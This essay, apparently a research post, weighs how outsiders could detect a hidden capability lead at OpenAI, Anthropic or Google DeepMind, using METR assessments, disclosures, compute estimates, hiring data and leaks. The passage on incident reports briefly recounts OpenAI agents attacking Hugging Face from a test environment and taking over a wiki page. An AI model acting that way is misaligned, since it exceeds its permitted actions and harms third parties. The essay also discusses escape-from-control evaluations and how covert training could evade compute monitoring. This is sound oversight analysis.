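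METR still needs such measures because benchmark growth shows up too late. In July, METR (2026) called acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", since researchers can observe it only once a model has the new abilities. Usage figures change earlier but are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for basing part of its February risk report on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR asked for better surveys and earlier indicators.

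The level of spending may be better evidence of a hidden lead than the number of agents. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, or about $13,000 in a month of 22 working days, and the top tenth use more than $7,000 a day. Few outsiders could afford that, even with the same model. But Anthropic and Google can, so the figures are much better evidence of a gap between AI companies and the public than of a gap between the companies themselves. These numbers are also good publicity for OpenAI, which repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay on what businesses can gain from AI.

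### One company at a time

An outsider who accepted every number in METR's assessment still couldn't tell whether Anthropic was pulling ahead of anyone. If nothing leaks between the companies, its lead grows by the difference between its speed and a rival's. This table takes METR's middle figure and its two outer ones and gives the change in Anthropic's lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace:

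| Anthropic's speed | Rival at the old speed | Rival at 1.4 times | Rival at twice the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | +3.6 | −1.2 | −8.4 |
| Twice | +12 | +7.2 | 0 |
| 3 times | +24 | +19.2 | +12 |

The same speed at Anthropic could mean a new one-year lead or no new lead. OpenAI's released models suggest that the right-hand column is closer to the truth, at least for OpenAI. Its best public score rose at about 1.8 times the usual rate between April and November, before allowing for revisions. If Anthropic moved at twice the old speed and OpenAI at 1.8 times, Anthropic would gain 2.4 months on OpenAI each year. But nobody has inspected OpenAI's internal models in the same way, and Google DeepMind is even less visible.

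METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight reviews or tests that each cover one company's models, reports or monitoring. Six concern Anthropic, two concern OpenAI and none concern Google. Outsiders therefore know most about the company that has let inspectors in most often. A company with a large hidden lead would have good reason to keep inspectors out, so such a lead could most easily exist at a company that hasn't been inspected.

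The same organisation can assess several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information mattered to its conclusions. But the pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, which is less commercially sensitive than how fast each company's research is moving. Ranking the companies would require them to let one evaluator run the same tests on their best models at about the same time.

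### How Anthropic described its own acceleration

Between August and November, Anthropic's public statements changed much more than its private estimates did. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

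| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | The central estimate is just below 2, and exceeding 2 is plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| First week of November | Filing for Anthropic's share sale | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
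| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice the old rate |
| 10 November | Amended filing | The company has met the threshold |

METR read the private version of the August report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa adds that the public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But "less than two" would have been equally true of a company at 1.2. Saying which side of a threshold a company is on gives outsiders almost no information when the company is close to it.

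METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statements went from "not yet" to "met" in three months, but the private figure in August was already near 2. The indicators are not identical, but they fit a fairly steady pace over those months better than a sudden acceleration. Someone who read only the public statements might have concluded that Anthropic's research had suddenly taken off.

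The filings deserve more weight than most company statements. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about important risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic might want investors to think its research is accelerating, but it would run a legal risk if it invented the evidence. As a listed company, it now has to report at least every quarter.

In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts either observation or expectation, so the company could declare the threshold met without saying that its current models had doubled the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

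Securities law also has no category for a hidden lead. Disclosure depends on what matters to investors, and a company can warn them that its research is accelerating without giving its best model's score or comparing it with a rival's. Alphabet, the listed parent of Google DeepMind, has many other businesses, so an AI advance would have to be larger to matter to its investors than to those of a company focused on AI.

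### Disclosure laws and auditors

Other laws deal with safety more directly. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the main state rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

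One provision of SB 53 relevant to a hidden lead requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A company could therefore take the lead with a model that falls outside the definition.

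Incident reports can reveal abilities that a company hasn't announced. Outsiders learned a good deal about OpenAI's agents when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a test environment over the summer. But such a report exists only when something goes wrong and the company admits it. A company with a large lead and well-behaved models would have no incidents to report, and companies don't always disclose the incidents they do have. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

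The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). But these powers may not cover unreleased models, which is where a hidden lead would be. The same outlet reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think a research exemption puts internal testing outside the law. If they are right, a company could keep a model outside the law by never selling it.

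Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

| Rule | What it brings out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | Scores and dates of unreleased models |
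| Illinois, from 2028 | Results of yearly audits | Anything that changes between audits |
| EU AI Act | Whatever the Commission finds in models it evaluates | Possibly models that remain in research |
| White House accord | Whether companies have auditors and controls | How the companies compare |
| Securities law | Risks that matter to investors | Details that would help competitors |

The accord is the most promising of these for comparing companies, since it puts auditors into all the leading American ones at about the same time. But it is voluntary, and auditors can check that a company follows its own safety procedures without measuring how good its best model is. It would help if the standards required auditors to record the same few facts at every company.

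### Models that never reach the public

Anthropic's August risk report revealed a model that the company was using only internally. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) says this model, called Model 2, was more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic had no plans to release it. If Anthropic had described its models only on release, Model 2 would never have appeared in a report. But the August report covered the period up to 15 July, so it had to include models in internal use.

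METR argued as early as January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public gets them, and that testing shortly before release is therefore not enough. Regular reports solve that problem, but they age quickly. Here the last column shows how far a company would advance at 28 ECI points a year, twice the recent public rate:

| Disclosure | Latest date covered | Published | Delay | Progress during the delay |
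|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research figures | Mid-August | 6 September | About 3 weeks | 1.7 points |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July | 14 August | 30 days | 2.3 points |
| METR's review of that report | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days | 8.7 points |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 29 October | 5 November | 7 days | 0.5 points |

By the time METR's review corrected the impression the August report gave, Anthropic could have advanced by more than the gap between its internal and public models in November. A quick report from an inspector already inside the company is much more useful than a careful one four months later.

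There are several proposals for getting better information. OpenAI thinks the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for third-party surveys and interviews, and for precise estimates from leading figures such as Kaplan of how much AI speeds up their staff. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough, so governments need to play a larger role.

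Most of these would improve the evidence about how fast research is moving. To find a hidden lead, outsiders mainly need to know how each company's best internal model scores on a shared set of tests and when employees began to use it. They could then calculate the gap between any two companies in points and in months. Publishing these facts would not reveal how the company built the model, so it would help competitors much less than publishing the material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Competitors would still learn how far behind they were, which might make them hurry.

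METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. This method could miss a company's best model if only ten researchers had access to it, because that day might never come and the people METR interviewed might not know the model existed. An inspector would have to find it in the records of how the company had used its chips.

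## Compute purchases and how the compute is used

Outsiders can't read those records, but they can estimate how many chips each company has. Compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to an Anthropic post that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chips need buildings, electricity and contracts, which leave far more traces than what a company does with the chips.

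A company with a hidden lead might buy far more chips than its products need, because its AI researchers could use them all. Or it might buy no more than its rivals do and quietly move capacity from customers to research. Outsiders would probably notice very large purchases, but they could easily miss a shift towards research.

| Sign | Open gradual | Common withholding | Single hidden lead | Can outsiders see it? |
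|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and data centres | Fast growth at every company | Fast growth at every company | Fast growth at every company, perhaps fastest at the leader | Roughly, and months late |
| Share of compute used for research | No clear trend | Rising at every company | Rising mainly at the leader | Only if the company reports it |
| Revenue compared with compute | The two grow together | Revenue lags at every company | Revenue lags at the leader | Partly, from company accounts |

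### Counting chips from outside

The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). They cover the end of 2025 and use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

Epoch estimates OpenAI's compute from its power capacity, which OpenAI disclosed grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 a year later. Epoch works out which Nvidia chips were on sale as that capacity came online, divides the power by what each type draws, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it also converts OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at the rental prices of the time, and gets 1.64 million.

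Anthropic's compute is harder to measure. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors, so it may be biased. That figure would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may use cheaper chips, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. Physical evidence includes an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, which holds about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

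It is hard to tell how much of Google's compute goes to DeepMind, because DeepMind shares chips with advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch estimates DeepMind's share at between a third and two thirds.

| Company | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | About half of compute spending went to research |
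| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Perhaps 1 million for research, on weak evidence |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Most compute spending went to research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | — | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | — |

The intervals overlap so much that how the companies rank is uncertain. If the middle estimates are right, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, that advantage equals only about two months of progress. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had roughly four to six times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, so none of them stood out for unusually heavy buying.

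These figures are now almost a year old. Anthropic has since signed agreements for more than ten gigawatts of new capacity, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That is about seven times what it had. Data on chip shipments are more recent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind's estimated stock at the end of 2025. But Google also rents TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so the shipments don't show whose research will use the chips.

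Satellite images and building permits can reveal large sites. The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and a company would struggle to hide a building that large. It is harder to tell who uses the chips inside. For example, Epoch thinks Anthropic is probably the only user of a large Amazon data centre in Mississippi, but isn't certain.

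### What accounts and revenue add

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public, gave outsiders a much better view of its finances. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue some notes, so the loss does not point to an enormous secret research programme. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, which leaves little room for large secret purchases.

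The commitments are much larger. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts them at $518 billion, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. The totals presumably include different contracts. Anthropic clearly expects to need a great deal of compute, but some of it is for serving customers rather than for research.

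Comparing revenue with compute costs is more informative. In 2025 Anthropic earned $4.5 billion and reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, or about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue. By mid-2026 revenue exceeded compute costs, according to the quarterly S-1 figures charted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). If Anthropic had been moving most of its capacity into secret research, its compute costs should have risen relative to revenue, so this is mild evidence against such a shift. The evidence is only mild because revenue grew so fast, from an annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Research spending could have tripled over those months and still shrunk as a share of revenue.

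Revenue is also a sign in its own right. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it the "benchmark" that is hardest to game, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

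Customers pay only for what a company sells, however, so revenue sets only a minimum for the value of its AI. A slowdown is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. That could happen if the company took chips away from customers, but Todd had predicted in the spring that a shortage of compute would slow it down, which would happen with or without a hidden lead.

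Todd also watches the price of renting chips. It used to fall by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI workers become very productive, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. So the price could in principle rise before any company released the model responsible. But Epoch AI found in May that customers' demand was growing much faster than supply, which could explain the whole increase. A market price also can't show which company is buying more.

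American accounting rules require companies to disclose what they spend on research and development. Now that Anthropic is listed, outsiders should be able to see within months if its research spending suddenly grows faster than the cost of serving customers. They can't yet make the same comparison for Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI isn't expected to sell shares to the public until next year. Alphabet reports $16.8 billion for a category that is mostly shared AI research but also includes some legal, staffing and charitable costs.

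### Moving chips without buying any

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that the number of chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

The percentages also show how large the two groups were:

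0.172 × other models' chips = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra-class chips

Other models must therefore have had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra-class models, so Astra-class models originally had about a quarter of the chips. Total use fell by only about 2%. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, not all of its compute.

Nothing about this shift was visible from outside, because OpenAI's buildings and cloud contracts stayed the same. The public found out a month later, and only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures. OpenAI was moving chips away from its strongest model for safety reasons, but a company with a hidden lead could move chips to a secret model just as quickly.

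Customers might notice if a company took chips away from them, because they would face higher prices, tighter usage limits or slower answers. A fast-growing company can avoid taking chips from customers by giving research most of its new ones. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, split evenly between customers and research, and grows to 450 units in a year, about as fast as OpenAI did in 2025. If it then gives customers 150 units and research 300, customers have three times as much compute and little reason to complain, while research has six times as much.

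Google has even more room to do this. Epoch's middle estimate is that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind used a little under half of them. If Google had moved a quarter of the rest to DeepMind, DeepMind's compute would have grown by about 30% without any new chips. That would have left less capacity for advertising, search and cloud customers, who might have complained.

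Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains how the company tracks its compute, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the results for 13–20 July. Safety work used about 6% of research compute, and research driven by AI used about 12%. Both are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's total compute goes to research rather than to customers.

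The 12% figure could still become a useful sign. If it rose to 50% at Anthropic and stayed near 12% at OpenAI, that would suggest Anthropic was automating its research sooner. So far, the data cover only one week at one company. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, which would make them more credible, though it dropped a similar check that METR had planned.

### A lead in algorithms

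A company can also get ahead by using its chips better. Kaplan's figure for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is under 10²⁶ operations. That includes the training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the announcement. Kaplan says better algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with what the leading companies own:

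chips needed = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds)

An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If each chip sustains 40% of that rate for 90 days, the run needs about 16,000 chips. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, it needs about 32,000. Either number is between 1% and 3% of Anthropic's estimated stock at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rent would be $70–140 million, compared with Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion that year.

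If Anthropic discovered a method that made training three times as efficient, it could train a much better model on the same chips, with no change in its orders, power use or bills. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, a threefold gain is worth nearly six months of progress.

Anthropic may already have a smaller advantage of this kind. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. This is weak evidence because, as he admits, Anthropic can't see their data. But he had less reason to exaggerate than someone advertising a product, since he was arguing for a stricter regulatory threshold, 10²⁵ operations, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

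"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the forum discussion, points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, part of their advantage came from compute.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with small final training runs, because they use only a small part of a company's research compute. Epoch AI estimates the share at about 12% for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and finds a similar share at OpenAI. Much of the rest goes to experiments. If Anthropic used half of its end-2025 chips for research, those chips could do enough computing in a year for 75 to 150 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

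Researchers need large experiments because some new methods work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. A company that could do only small runs might discard it.

Some evidence also suggests that a company can make discoveries with less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Compute requirements doubled every year for the improvements that took significant resources to develop, but Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically.

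Kaplan's claim is probably right for long leads, because a single good idea may need few chips but a steady supply of ideas needs many experiments. Outsiders can therefore use compute to help rule out a long hidden lead at a company with very few chips. They can't use it to tell which of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is ahead, since all three have plenty. Todd suspected in the spring that an unusually large training run explained the Mythos jump. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz now thinks that better use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

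### How small a secret project could be

Most work on detecting secret AI projects is about countries or companies that break an agreement to slow down. One proposal for such an agreement, Plan A, would make new algorithms public and rely on inspectors to watch every large group of chips. Its scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. According to Plan A, inspectors would very likely find a project of that size.

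| Project | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 16,000–32,000 | 25–50 megawatts |
| Covert project in Plan A | 500,000 | 400 megawatts with Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| All of Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 1,400 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt site is easy to see from space, though its purpose may not be obvious, while a 25-megawatt site looks like any other data centre. A company could also rent chips instead of building a site. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there were many other chips to rent.

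backslashN worries that Kaplan's figure is very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed. Vladimir_Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that even with the newest methods, a model as good as Fable 5 could still take 10²⁶ operations, and a model as good as Fable 5.2 would take more.

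The table also understates how much compute a secret project would need to take the lead. One training run is enough to copy other developers' methods. To get ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic, the project would have to discover new ones, and the experiments could take several times as much compute as the final run. A small secret project is therefore more likely to be a few months behind the frontier than far ahead of it.

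A leading AI company could run a secret project as large as Plan A's in its publicly known data centres, using about 40% as many chips as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Satellite images might reveal an unknown developer, but they can't distinguish one secret project from the thousands of other jobs running in a known company's data centres. Employees who were counting on the same chips for their own experiments are the most likely to notice it.

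## Hiring, departures, leaks and silence in publication

Employees who notice a secret project can leave, talk to a reporter or keep quiet. Researchers at the leading companies also know one another and often change employers, so they may hear of a lead long before the public does. Their behaviour should differ between the three worlds:

| Sign | Open gradual | Common withholding | Single hidden lead |
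|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers go | Wherever pay and conditions are best | Wherever pay and conditions are best | Towards the leader, if word gets round |
| Whom companies hire | All levels, as revenue grows | Fewer juniors at every company | Fewer people at the leader first |
| How long staff stay | Depends on pay and conditions | Depends on pay and conditions | Longest at the leader, unless its work alarms them |
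| Leaks about strong models | Few | From several companies | Mainly from the leader |
| Papers on methods | Appear as usual | Dry up everywhere | Dry up mainly at the leader |

### Who moves where

Zeki, a British data company, uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports its figures from August:

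| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | — |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Anthropic's 22 is partly a result of its growth, because a company that is expanding quickly makes many hires for each person it loses:

hires per departure = 1 + (growth rate ÷ departure rate)

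By this formula, Anthropic loses about 7% of these staff a year and OpenAI about 21%. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 21%, its ratio would have been about 8. Growth therefore explains only a small part of the difference, and Anthropic does retain staff better.

Earlier data show the same pattern. According to Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Dataconomy reports that Anthropic still employed 80% of its new hires at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

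Anthropic was attracting its rivals' staff a year before it took first place on Epoch's public index in June 2026. This could mean that researchers knew it was already ahead. But the hiring may have caused the later success, since good researchers build good models.

OpenAI is a better test because it kept o1 private for about ten months, until September 2024. Two prominent researchers left for Anthropic during those months, so a secret advance evidently wasn't enough to keep them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, left in May and accused the company of neglecting safety. John Schulman, a co-founder, left in August.

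### Pay, shares and safety

Money can also pull researchers towards a company that is behind. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* gives an incomplete list of 27 publicly reported moves between six AI companies from January 2025 to August 2026. Twelve of the 27 people left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, when Meta was trying to catch up. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop. Amodei refused to match them and said his staff were staying anyway.

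Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also had shares that might soon be worth much more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about six times what Google paid before going public, adjusted for inflation. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* adds that OpenAI let new employees take ownership of their stock sooner, to fend off recruiters.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 will help separate the two explanations. If unsold shares were keeping people there, departures should rise once employees are free to sell, and OpenAI, which hasn't listed yet, should become more attractive to recruits. If departures stay at only about 7% a year, something else is keeping people at Anthropic, though that could as easily be its culture as a lead.

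High pay for talent is a poor sign of a lead because all the main companies offer it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, puts the largest packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company could have reason to pay that much even without a great secret at stake. OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025 came to about $313 million a week, so a recruit who saved the company one week of work could justify a $300 million package.

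Disputes over safety lead people to leave AI companies, and a hidden lead might make those disputes worse. Curi reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. A company with a secret model might therefore lose staff if the model frightened them or gain staff if it excited them, so retention alone can't show which company is ahead.

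### What DeepMind's departures suggest

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of each other. If most researchers believed that one company was far ahead, more of those leaving would probably have gone to the same company. The split is mild evidence against a large lead that is widely known in the field, but much weaker evidence against one that only a few insiders know about.

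These departures are more useful as evidence about Google, whose internal models are the least visible. In August, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to launch a startup with three other senior researchers. Dean would surely have known if Google had a large lead, and that would have been an odd time to leave, though people leave after 27 years for many reasons. Suppose the chance of such a departure was 0.1 if Google had a large lead and 0.3 if it didn't. A 10% belief in a hidden lead at Google would then fall to about 4%. The exact figures are guesses.

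DeepMind may be gaining specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, even if their share of its staff is falling. Zeki found that they made up 19.2% of those who left and 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan reports as a net loss. But at two hires per departure, DeepMind would hire about 31 of them for every 19 who left. These figures don't show whether DeepMind is replacing its best people with equally good ones.

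### Fewer junior hires

If AI takes over research work, a company should need fewer people, starting with the least experienced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents under employees' direct guidance worked six hours for every hour employees worked themselves. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%.

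A smaller share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, says Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff tripled too, it had twice as many juniors as before.

Junior hiring has also fallen sharply at companies that aren't building frontier AI. SignalFire (2026) estimates that entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies is about 65% below its 2019 level. The fall at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of anything special there. About a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI, which is a more specific sign. But that figure comes from the company's own study, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) notes that outside researchers questioned the company's motives for publishing the study just before it sold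 shares.

A stronger sign of a hidden lead would be one company no longer hiring experienced researchers while its rivals were still bidding for them. Anthropic has kept hiring. But its growth doesn't rule out a lead, because human attention has become the bottleneck. Agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. As long as that is true, better AI makes each additional supervisor more valuable.

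### How departures shrink a lead

A researcher who joins a rival knows which ideas worked and which took six months and failed, even though the model and chips stay behind. Contracts forbid passing on trade secrets, but the researcher can't forget which approaches are worth trying.

If n people know a secret method, and each has a chance m of moving to a rival in a given year, then:

chance that at least one takes it to a rival = 1 − (1 − m)^n

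The three main destinations took 60% of DeepMind's leavers. If the same share of leavers from other companies went to rivals, m would be about 4% at Anthropic's departure rate and 13% at OpenAI's:

| People who know the method | Chance within a year if m is 4% | Chance within a year if m is 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 75% |
| 50 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 200 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A company can improve these odds by telling fewer people and paying them more to stay. It can also use noncompete clauses, which temporarily bar departing employees from joining a rival. After a six-month wait, a researcher arrives with knowledge that is six months old, and the faster research moves, the less useful that knowledge is.

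Departures matter most when a lead compounds, because such a lead levels off sooner and at a smaller size if the people who leave join a rival and help it catch up.

Recruits also tell their new employer, at least roughly, how far it is ahead of or behind their old one. Competitors can therefore be well aware of a lead that is hidden from the public. Amodei has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His statement is better evidence against a hidden lead at a rival than against one at Anthropic, because he has hired many people from OpenAI and DeepMind, and if either were far ahead, he could use that as an argument for the regulation he wants.

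### The Axios account

The most important leak so far is the one Mills reported for the news site Axios on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. According to the sources, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, though none yet far surpassed humans in virtually every field.

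Accounts from employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic of models far beyond their public ones fit common withholding best. If only OpenAI had a large hidden lead, Anthropic's employees would have little reason to describe such a model, and the same would be true of OpenAI's employees if only Anthropic had the lead. If the chance of such accounts from both companies is 0.5 under common withholding, 0.1 with a single hidden lead and 0.05 in the open gradual world, they favour common withholding by 5 to 1 over a single hidden lead and by 10 to 1 over the open gradual world.

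Many of the two dozen sources were probably describing the same few models, so they count as fewer than two dozen independent signs. Some may also have wanted to encourage a slowdown. Insiders use far more computing than customers do, so the sources may have been impressed partly by the amount of computing and not only by the model. Parekh compares a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in 36 hours with the most expensive consumer plan, which allows about 3 million in that time.

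An employee could honestly use "far more powerful" to describe Anthropic's 6.9-point gap in November, which amounts to only about two months of progress at the internal rate. OpenAI's gap might be half or twice as large, and its employees could use the same words. The account is therefore consistent with one company leading the other by several months, and it doesn't mention Google.

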